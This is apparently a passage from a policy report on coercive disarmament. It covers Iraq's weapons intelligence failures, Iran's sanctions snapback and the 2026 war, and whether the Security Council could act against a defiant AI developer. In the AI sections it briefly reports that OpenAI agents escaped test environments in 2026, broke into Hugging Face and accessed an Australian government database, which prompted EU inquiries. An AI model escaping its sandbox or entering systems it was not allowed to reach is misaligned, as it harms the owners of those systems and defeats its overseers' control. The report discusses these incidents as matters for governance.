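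The commission did not blame analysts for starting from the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons. Iraq had used them and lied about them, and in 1991 the agencies had been shocked to learn how much of its nuclear programme they had missed. But over time analysts came, in effect, to demand evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 about rockets made from aluminium tubes of exactly the same size and material as the ones it later tried to buy, but analysts called the rocket explanation a cover story. When human sources said that Iraq had no banned weapons, intelligence officers tended to treat this as disinformation.

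In twelve years the agencies produced no study of whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region told the commission that it would have been very hard to publish the idea, even as a devil's advocate exercise. In its own review, dated January 2006, the CIA similarly admitted that analysts had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate" (quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing*, 2012).

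One of Powell's intercepts recorded an Iraqi officer ordering another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up, which Powell presented as concealment. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a Pentagon study of captured Iraqi records concluded he had misread the exchange. By then Iraq was trying to cooperate, and its attempt to clear away what was left of the old programmes looked like an attempt to hide them.

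The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, and the analysts denied that it had. New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* puts more blame on Bush and Tony Blair, saying they chose the intelligence that suited them. Both explanations can be true, since politicians can leave out doubts that analysts expressed even when the analysts' mistake was honest. The commission, which drew on Lord Butler's review of British intelligence and on Australian and Israeli inquiries, noted that other major services had also believed Iraq was armed.

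### Why a disarmed Iraq kept obstructing

Saddam told his American interrogator that he had been deliberately ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran. He believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved him in the 1980s war with Iran and had helped keep the Americans out of Baghdad in 1991. Before the invasion, one source had told American intelligence that Iraq would never admit to having no weapons because doing so would be suicide in the Middle East.

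For years Iraq had said publicly that it had no banned weapons. If Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, he needed Iran to disbelieve these denials while the Security Council believed them. The political scientist Reid Pauly, whose chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, found no new evidence for this explanation. Saddam also had a reason to give it to his interrogator, since a clever bluff would look better in the history books than fear or confusion. Deterring Iran was probably one of his motives, but the case for it depends heavily on what prisoners said after the war.

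Fear for Saddam's safety better explains why Iraq kept inspectors out of particular buildings. Duelfer thought the inspectors and the president's security organizations were bound to clash. This fear does not explain Iraq's elaborate lies about bacterial growth medium.

Iraq's government was also confused about its own weapons. Duelfer estimated that only six or seven senior officials had known of Saddam's decision to halt the programmes. Saddam's generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and many commanders apparently kept expecting chemical weapons to appear if the ordinary defences failed. Scientists were afraid to report failure, so Saddam could not be sure what he had either. Pipes's *About Those Iraqi WMD* quotes the Pentagon study's conclusion that even for him there was "always some element of doubt about the truth". Officials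 in such a system could easily hide documents without orders, as seems to have happened in two cases where scientists kept enrichment papers and equipment.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, offers a fuller explanation of Iraq's behaviour. Iraq could not get sanctions lifted while it denied what it had done, but each new admission exposed an earlier lie and made governments less willing to lift them. Saddam's subordinates made the problem worse because they feared a disclosure might anger him even if he had authorized it. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, a blog post quoting the scholar Gudrun Harrer, gives the small example of a filament-winding machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. If Iraq had admitted to it, the inspectors would only have asked what else it had left out.

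The captured recordings support this explanation quite directly. In May 1995 Saddam's advisers discussed how much to admit about biological weapons. Tariq Aziz wanted to admit enough that France and Russia could defend Iraq in the Council. Hussein Kamel advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons, and wondered how to "close" the file on the missing 17 tons of growth medium. Three months later he defected to Jordan. Within a week an Iraqi official had listed the programmes Kamel knew about and noted which ones Iraq had declared, and Iraq then admitted to all of them.

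The CIA later judged that Iraq had largely stopped hiding things in 1995. But at the time, analysts took the boxes on Kamel's farm as proof of how good Iraq was at deception.

Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer's account puts too much of the blame on Iraq. A government under pressure has a reason to comply only if it believes compliance will end the pressure, and by the late 1990s Saddam did not believe it would. He told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In 1998, about a week before the break with the inspectors, he said he was afraid his colleagues might think Iraq still had hidden weapons, and assured them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Because he was speaking in private, this is strong evidence of what he believed. It also suggests that people at the top of the government were not certain whether Iraq still had hidden weapons.

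The recordings cannot always be taken at face value. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given the Americans "everything", including his biological weapons, when Iraq had not declared a biological programme and was about to enlarge Al Hakam. Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Iraq let inspectors back in late 2002, when it had little reason to trust American promises. The threat of invasion explains that better. The cheater's dilemma can explain why Iraq found it so hard to stop lying, but not why it started. In the spring of 1991 it lied because it hoped to keep some of its weapons programmes.

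### A Bayesian illustration

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a belief when new evidence comes in. It can show how a reasonable person might have watched Iraq in 2002 and 2003 and remained convinced that it had banned weapons. The numbers below are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 countries like Iraq, 900 have banned weapons, so the starting belief, or prior, is 90 percent. Inspectors are obstructed by 90 percent of the countries with weapons and by 70 percent of those without, for reasons like Saddam's. This gives 810 obstructive countries with weapons and 70 without. Anyone who sees obstruction should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of weapons from 90 percent to 92 percent (810 out of 880).

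Then inspectors search these 880 countries. They have a 30 percent chance of finding nothing in a country with weapons, and they always find nothing in a country without them. The search comes up empty in 243 countries with weapons and in all 70 without, so about 78 percent of the countries with empty searches (243 of 313) have weapons. An empty search lowers the estimate considerably, but weapons are still much more likely than not.

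With other priors, the same evidence gives very different answers:

| Prior | After obstruction | After inspectors find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 99 percent | 97 percent |
| 90 percent | 92 percent | 78 percent |
| 70 percent | 75 percent | 47 percent |
| 50 percent | 56 percent | 28 percent |

Two governments could agree on everything that happened in Iraq that winter and still disagree about whether it had banned weapons. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva describes everyone in the Bush administration as absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing them. People that certain were unlikely to change their minds after a few months of searches that found nothing.

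Misunderstanding Iraq's motives also affects the estimate. Someone who thinks a disarmed country would obstruct only 20 percent of the time goes from 90 percent to 98 percent confidence that Iraq is armed after seeing obstruction, and is still at 92 percent after the empty search. Someone who thinks Iraq can hide anything learns nothing from the search. The Robb-Silberman commission described roughly this mistake, in which an analyst treats every empty building as proof of good concealment and so cannot discover that he is wrong.

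The 30 percent figure should vary by type of weapon. A nuclear programme needs large plants and special equipment, so inspectors with good access might miss one only 5 percent of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, the final estimate drops to 37 percent. This is one reason Mohamed ElBaradei's findings in March 2003 deserved more weight than they got.

More searching would also have helped. If a second search had the same chance of missing weapons and was independent of the first, finding nothing again would lower the probability that Iraq had weapons from 78 percent to 51. A third empty search would lower it to 24. Real searches are not independent, because inspectors who miss a hiding place in January may well miss it again in March. Even so, the several months that Hans Blix wanted could have changed a fair-minded estimate a good deal.

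The commission conceded that even a better analysis would probably have concluded that Saddam still had his programmes, which is consistent with a probability like 78 percent. But the agencies had expressed "high confidence" in their conclusions. If the probability of weapons is 78 percent, going to war carries a 22 percent risk that they do not exist, and a government might want to search for longer before taking that risk.

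### Did inspections and sanctions work?

New Lines argues that the inspectors were right and the intelligence was wrong. Duelfer's findings support much of this. Saddam destroyed his weapons in 1991 because the inspections were tougher than he had expected and he wanted sanctions lifted. He gave up the biological programme in 1995 to get sanctions relief, and until 1998 UN monitoring made it risky to misuse civilian factories. Iraq did not resume making chemical weapons even in the four years without inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this to Iraq's hope of escaping sanctions or its fear of attack.

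But the inspectors could not have told the Council that Iraq was disarmed. New Lines acknowledges that without access after 1998, they could not rule out that Iraq had resumed its weapons programs. The Iraq Inquiry notes that UNSCOM never accounted for some 16,000 unfilled chemical munitions or about 4,000 tons of the main ingredients for chemical agents.

The Iraq Survey Group's difficulties are probably the best evidence of how hard it was to prove that Iraq had disarmed. The group worked in an occupied country, with captured archives and Saddam's ministers in prison, and after more than a year it still could not document that Iraq had destroyed all its biological agent. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told the Senate he could not rule out that someone had moved material abroad before the war, though he did not believe Iraq had kept any stocks. Looting and the insurgency made some of the group's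 work harder than the UN's had been, but UN inspectors had no power to arrest a minister and question him for months.

Defenders of the war also argue that containment was failing, and Duelfer gives them some support. He estimated that the income Iraq could spend freely grew from about $250 million in 1996 to $2.76 billion in 2001. Iraq imported at least 380 missile engines, and hundreds of companies came to its trade fair in November 2001. Duelfer thought Saddam was close to escaping sanctions and might well have stayed in power without the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also doubted the United States could have kept up the military pressure of early 2003 for long, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. was 'almost all wrong' on Iraq threat, report says*.

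This argument is strongest for missiles. Iraq used its new money and freedom to work on missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but the group found no sign that it had restarted its nuclear programme or the production of chemical or biological weapons. That could have changed once sanctions ended and Saddam no longer had to worry about getting them lifted. Inspections and sanctions disarmed Iraq, apart from the missiles, but they did not enable outsiders to be sure of it, and nobody knows how long Iraq would have stayed disarmed without them.

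### What this means for enforcement

Since complete proof of disarmament is often impossible, the Council has to decide early which gaps matter and what would close them. UNMOVIC did something like this when it sorted the open questions about Iraq into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do to settle each one. But it finished the work in March 2003, days before the invasion.

A mistaken accusation also makes the next one less persuasive, even if that one is true. Suppose a doubtful member of the Council thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some country has a secret weapons programme, and a powerful state then announces that it does. If the member believes the state would say this 90 percent of the time when it was true and 10 percent of the time when it was false, the member's estimate should rise to 69 percent. If, after a case like Iraq, the member believes the state would say it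 50 percent of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise only to 31 percent. These numbers are invented too, but a drop of that size could easily leave a resolution one vote short of the nine required.

An accuser can win back some of this trust by letting independent inspectors test its evidence before it asks for a vote. The IAEA's full results on the aluminium tubes and the Niger documents reached the Council only on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the attack.

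## Whether today's Security Council could issue such a mandate: Iran and AI

A new disarmament mandate would still need nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Iran is the closest recent parallel to Iraq, because it too faced accusations of secret nuclear work, Council sanctions, inspectors and eventually a war. The permanent members have so far only discussed AI, but some have said plainly what they would oppose.

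### How snapback got round the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States to limit its nuclear programme. The Council endorsed this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in Resolution 2231, which also provided for lifting the UN's nuclear sanctions on Iran. Governments that distrusted Iran wanted to be able to bring the sanctions back, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution. Snapback avoided this problem by changing what the Council would vote on:

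1. A participant in the agreement notifies the Council that it believes Iran is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. The notification starts a 30-day countdown.
3. The Council votes on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The Council's president can introduce the draft if nobody else does.
4. The sanctions return at the end of the 30 days unless the Council has adopted such a draft, which takes nine votes and no veto, as RFE/RL (2025) explained.

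A single American, British or French veto in this vote would have been enough to restore the sanctions. Russia and China could not have used their own vetoes to prevent this, because a veto could only help to end the relief.

Under Resolution 1284, Iraq's sanctions relief would have lapsed every 120 days unless the Council renewed it. Iran's relief continued unless a participant in the nuclear deal complained, so companies had somewhat more reason to risk investing there.

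The procedure also avoided a dispute like the one over Resolution 1441, in which governments could not agree on who should judge Iraq's violations. Under Resolution 2231, a participant's own belief was enough to start the countdown. That gave a single accuser a lot of power, but only until 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire.

### Britain, France and Germany restore the sanctions

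The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. According to France, Iran stopped keeping its commitments in 2019. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They had until about mid-September to do so, because a countdown started later would have run past the resolution's expiry.

Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) summarizes the three governments' evidence. Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. Several hundred kilograms of it, enriched to 60 percent, had been unaccounted for since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. The governments had offered to extend the agreement if Iran restored the IAEA's access, accounted for this uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

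In September Iran agreed with the IAEA on procedures for resuming cooperation, but the agreement apparently contained no deadlines. On 19 September South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, called a vote on a draft resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, while nine members voted against and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension to allow more diplomacy, but the proposal failed on 26 September by the same vote.

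Both drafts fell five votes short, so the United States, Britain and France did not need their vetoes. Under snapback, Iran's supporters had to find a majority. This made a difference to the outcome, because the nine members who voted against the drafts had enough votes to pass an ordinary sanctions resolution, but Russia and China could have vetoed it.

Some elected members gave practical reasons for their votes. According to the UN's account of the second meeting, Sierra Leone wanted "concrete and timebound steps" from Iran, while Slovenia wanted precise conditions for any extension. Both complaints were reasonable, since the draft offered Iran more time without requiring anything in return.

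China, Iran and Russia had already rejected the whole procedure in a letter of 2 September. They argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback because they had sided with the United States after it left the agreement, kept some of their own sanctions and not tried other remedies first. According to the UN's account of the first vote, Britain answered that to use snapback, a participant only had to notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance.

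Britain had the simpler argument, since the three governments were still participants and had given the notification. The objection about fairness is harder to dismiss. China said American pressure had deprived Iran of the economic benefits it was promised and left it no choice but to reduce its compliance. A state that gets little in return for complying has less reason to continue, as Iraq's leaders had concluded in the 1990s. But the loss of those benefits does not explain why Iran needed so much uranium enriched to 60 percent.

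The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September. Britain said every UN member had to comply with them. Russia's ambassador had told the Council the day before, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognize

Snapback could restore the sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent, but it could not make either country help enforce them. It revived the committee overseeing the sanctions and authorized a panel of experts to monitor them. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts for the panel, but the Council never approved them.

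On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. The Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the resolution. Russia's ambassador said the panel had no legal basis because snapback had been illegal. The American deputy ambassador replied that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners.

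The sanctions are still formally in force. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalize work on ballistic missiles. But the Council no longer has an independent panel to report who is violating them. Russia ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way in March 2024. France, Germany, Britain and the United States could set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as governments did after the North Korean panel ended. That team could publish evidence, but Russia and China would find it easier to dismiss than a UN panel's.

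The sanctions on Iraq were also evaded, but the Soviet Union and China had voted for them, and years passed before governments openly stopped enforcing them. Before the restored sanctions on Iran even took effect, two permanent members denied that the sanctions existed. A future snapback rule would need to cover monitoring as well as sanctions, so that the experts' mandate also continued unless the Council voted to end it.

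It would also be harder to negotiate. Russia and China accepted the procedure in 2015, when the Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously. They have since seen Western governments use it over their objections, and will probably be more careful about accepting it again.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran in joint strikes that, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but both have kept carrying out strikes, though less intensely than at first. The United States says it is blockading Iran's ports on the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. Iran claims control of the Strait of Hormuz and continues to claim responsibility for attacks on shipping there.

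*Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (Reuters, 2026) reported that several days of talks between Iran and Qatari mediators had changed the proposals but produced no breakthrough. A week later President Donald Trump called renewed American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). On 7 December the talks were still stalled.

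There is no sign that the Council authorized any of this. The restored sanctions do not permit force, and Russia and China could have vetoed a resolution that did. Five months before the war, they had refused to accept even the sanctions. Without authorization, the United States and Israel would have to rely on another legal ground, such as self-defence, which Israel claimed after bombing Osiraq in 1981.

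The blockade contrasts especially clearly with 1990, when the United States waited for Resolution 665 before stopping ships, to keep Soviet support. In 2026 it had much less reason to wait, since Russia and China were unlikely to support it anyway. In Voeten's terms, the United States used its outside option, and their vetoes gave Russia and China no influence over whether the war began.

Military action has not solved the verification problem. Since the strikes of June 2025, IAEA inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. Operation Desert Fox in 1998 similarly left the UN with no inspectors in Iraq.

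### Duelfer on repeating the 1991 model

Charles Duelfer, who was deputy head of UNSCOM before he led the Iraq Survey Group, expects the war to end with a political agreement and intrusive inspections. In *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*, he treats Iraq in 1991 as a useful but imperfect model for that outcome.

He stresses that UNSCOM's work was coercive disarmament under a ceasefire rather than a peace treaty, so governments could resume military action if Iraq did not comply. He does not discuss who could decide to resume it, a question that later divided the Council. For Iran, that question would need an answer before inspections began.

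Duelfer finds it hard to imagine the Council running such inspections again, especially with as strong an American role as UNSCOM had. The IAEA has the most expertise, and governments might give it special coercive powers. But he doubts this would satisfy the United States, because the agency answers to many states, including some with a veto in the Council. He also thinks an inspection body run by the United States alone is unlikely. He mentions two other options, the Board of Peace, which Trump initiated, and a new organization built for the purpose, but does not recommend either.

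The September vetoes support his doubts about the Council. Russia and China would not let a panel of experts report on sanctions, so they would be very unlikely to approve inspectors with the right to search anywhere in Iran. Their position could change if Iran accepted such inspectors as part of a peace agreement, because a veto would no longer protect Iran from something it opposed.

Duelfer also warns that the work would be harder than in ordinary treaty inspections. War has destroyed or scattered records, buildings and equipment, and inspectors might meet unexploded bombs, leaking toxic agents and armed groups that the government does not control. He expects the inspections to need American troops on the ground even if the war does not. Their presence would make the inspectors look less independent, which was already a serious problem for UNSCOM, whose American connections were much less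 visible.

### The Council's first discussions of AI safety

On 24 September 2025, South Korea's president chaired an open Council debate on AI and international security. Guterres asked for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for humans to keep control of every decision about using nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, warned that people might misuse AI or lose control of it. But much of the debate was about military uses and unequal access to AI. Sierra Leone and Panama called for international rules, the UN reported.

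The debate did not lead to joint action by the five permanent members. France was the only one to join Slovenia, Denmark and Greece in a statement on 31 December about AI's benefits and risks for international security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* argues that the Council now has to work out how to respond.

By September 2026 the risks were less hypothetical. In July, agents built by the American company OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. On 23 September, the day the Council met again, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

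This meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a possible loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France called the meeting and argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The heads of OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic, another American AI company, spoke alongside Bengio.

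They had several specific suggestions, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do and how risky they are.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with ways for states to verify one another's commitments.
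- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to have to share full records of what their AI agents do.

Bengio also called for frontier AI to require a licence. The meeting was a briefing, and none of these suggestions bound anyone.

### What the five permanent members want

The table compares what the permanent members said at the two meetings. The 2025 positions come from the UN's account, and the 2026 positions from *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), which summarizes all five statements in Chinese.

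| Member | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | The world should reach a consensus on global AI governance | Governments should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security |
| France | AI should promote peace and the common good | States should make common rules within the UN and create a global governance mechanism |
| Russia | AI's benefits may widen the gap between rich and poor countries | Humans must keep control of AI, but each state should decide on the controls nationally |
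| United Kingdom | The way forward is resilience | Governments must ensure safety, make companies transparent and prepare better for accidents |
| United States | It rejects centralized international control | Rapid progress is no reason to pause |

The American position was clear at both meetings. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare 2025) contrasts this with the many speakers who wanted formal measures on military AI. The American statement also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that it said endanger progress.

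A year later Kratsios accepted that governments should talk about AI, but said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

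Russia's position is less hostile in tone but also leaves little room for a Council mandate. Russia wants governments to conduct their discussions by consensus and each state to choose its own controls. That would be hard to reconcile with a resolution ordering a state to shut down a laboratory.

France and China come closest to supporting common rules, though each has other aims. President Emmanuel Macron wants public bodies to be able to audit AI models, but he also said France intends to compete in building them. China's calls for global governance have been fairly general, and a government can support governance in principle while opposing specific rules that would restrict its own companies. Britain wants stronger safeguards, but it did not clearly say that the Council should impose them.

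The Council also faces institutional obstacles. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) finds that the Council has done little to work out when AI counts as a threat to the peace under Article 39, and that it lacks regular access to technical experts. The paper says the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body or even a separate agenda item for AI, and recommends adapting existing procedures instead.

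That would be useful for learning about AI, but the legal uncertainty is probably not the main obstacle to coercion, since the members could apply Article 39 to an AI developer if they wanted to. Even modest language about AI can be hard to agree on, though. On 11 September 2026 the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, and UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks over the statement's wording on new technology.

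### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China made more progress on AI with each other than in the Council. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

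This was a limited commitment. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although some analysts thought working groups and regular contacts could keep problems from escalating.

The two governments described the arrangement in slightly different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement as referring to "SI incidents" and the Chinese government's as referring to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments probably meant the same thing, but neither announcement defined an incident.

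In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He wanted a channel through which each side could quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The first talks had not begun by 17 November, and it is unclear whether they took place before the end of the month.

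The channel could help during an accident, when both governments may want to stop the damage and avoid mistaking the accident for an attack. It would help less if a government was hiding an incident or approved of the work that caused it. The channel does not give either country inspectors or permission to act against a developer in the other.

### Which measures have support

The permanent members' votes on Iran and their statements on AI suggest the following:

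| Measure | Permanent members in favour | Permanent members opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Restored UN sanctions on Iran | Britain, France, United States | China, Russia |
| UN experts to monitor those sanctions | Britain, France, United States | China, Russia |
| International discussion of AI risks | All five have taken part | None |
| Warnings about AI incidents | China and the United States, through their own channel | None has said so |
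| Common international AI rules | France, and China in general terms | United States; Russia prefers national controls |
| A pause in frontier AI development | None has proposed one | United States |
| Compulsory measures against an AI developer | None has proposed any | Not tested, but the American and Russian positions make agreement unlikely |

The measures with the widest support are voluntary. Governments can discuss risks and exchange warnings without giving up control over their own companies, and they can stop if they dislike the results.

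Agreeing on a goal is also much easier than agreeing to enforce it. At their September summit, China and the United States both said that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, but China had vetoed the expert panel only about a week earlier.

The declared opposition on AI may not last. A serious accident could change minds, and the United States will not always have the same president. American officials have also objected to general rules that would restrict American companies. They might vote differently on sanctions against a single foreign laboratory, since they supported binding sanctions on Iran while rejecting global governance of AI. But if that laboratory were in China, China could veto the sanctions.

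## How the Iraq model would apply to a defiant AI developer

Who could lawfully stop a defiant AI developer depends largely on where it works and which governments support it. The table applies the four questions used for Iraq to three hypothetical cases.

| | Its host has no veto and no protector | A permanent member backs it | It defies its own government, which is an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could authorize measures? | The Security Council | Only the backer, directly or through a treaty it has joined | That government and its courts |
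| On what evidence? | Enough to win nine votes and avoid a veto | Enough to persuade the backer | Whatever national law requires |
| With what pressure? | An embargo on chips and money, perhaps force | Withheld chips, and offers of restraint in return | Fines, seizure, arrest |
| How would the measure end? | As the resolution provides | As the backer agrees | By compliance, a court ruling or a change in the law |

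### A developer in a state without a veto

Suppose a company builds a large data centre in a small state with cheap electricity, starts training a model there and ignores other governments' demands to stop. This case is the closest to Iraq. The Council could find a threat to the peace even if the host had broken no law. It could then order all UN members to stop supplying the company, and order the host to shut the data centre and admit inspectors. To authorise bombing or seizing the site, the Council's resolution would need a further phrase such as "all necessary means".

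The government hosting the developer would probably be easier to persuade than Saddam Hussein. Iraq's weapons programmes belonged to the state, and an honest disclosure would have exposed its leaders' lies. A government that only sells land and electricity to a foreign company has less to hide, and can blame the company. It would lose some revenue, but other governments could compensate it, which the Security Council failed to do for Jordan and Turkey.

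Doubtful Council members would want to know what the company was training and why it was dangerous. Sales records and satellite pictures can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not what a model will be able to do, which nobody can reliably predict before training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes limits on the amount of computation. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A numerical limit would spare the Council an argument about each new model, though its members would first have to agree on the number.

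The Council would also need a realistic way to end the embargo. A single permanent member could veto the lifting of an open-ended embargo (the reverse veto) or the renewal of one limited to six months. Either kind would work better with a test that inspectors can apply, such as whether they have sealed or removed the chips. The Council should not demand proof that the company has kept no copy of its model, because nobody could provide it. Iraq could not prove that it had no weapons left, and a model is much easier to copy than a weapon.

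### When the developer's own government wants it to stop

A government can enforce its own laws on its own territory without the UN's permission, but it needs a law that covers the case. Scher and colleagues list some American precedents. The Constitution lets the government take private property, which could include chips, for public use if it pays compensation. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions. Federal law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional.

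Congress wrote none of these laws to stop an AI training run, and a company ordered to stop one would probably challenge the order in court. But a court can compel the company to hand over documents, hear experts from both sides and issue a ruling that binds both parties. The Security Council had no comparable way to settle its arguments over Iraq.

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. No member state can veto its decisions. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that makers of the most advanced models must address several risks, including loss of human control. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The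 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The European Commission's strongest power, set out in *Article 93*, is to ask a company to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can hold talks with the company first. If the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the company a clearer way to end its case than Iraq ever had.

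The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026. Neither company is a defiant developer in the sense used here, since the Commission has not told them to stop their work. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

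The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover the incidents, which happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat them as failures to assess risk. The dispute matters because a model may be dangerous before its developer sells it. Withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop its maker from training another in California, and a fine of 3 percent may seem cheap to a company that expects to dominate the industry. The Commission also has few people for the work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), fewer than half the number of inspectors UNMOVIC had in Iraq in February 2003.

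A company that loses to its own government might also send its model abroad and continue there. The government would then need other countries to refuse the company chips and computing services.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined American chip controls

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have already restricted AI inputs together, though their aim was to limit China's access to advanced technology. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies make the machines that produce them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld permission to ship these machines to China since 2019.

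On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American equipment makers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could take their business. By late January 2023 newspapers had reported a deal between the three governments, which published no text. In March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that ASML would also need licences to export some of its next most advanced machines. Japan announced licences for 23 kinds of equipment. Neither government named China as the target. The Japanese rules took effect on 23 July and the Dutch rules on 1 September.

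The two governments had security concerns of their own, but the United States could also restrict some sales without their agreement. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the United States claims legal authority over some foreign products made with American technology. In October 2023 it used this authority to restrict certain older ASML machines. A year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines. As in Voeten's model of the Council, an ally may prefer to help write a restriction when it expects the United States to impose one anyway.

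Each government acted under its own export law, so none needed the Council's approval. They also avoided the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group that decides by consensus and includes Russia. The technology's possible military uses were sufficient grounds for the controls, so the governments did not have to prove that China had broken a rule.

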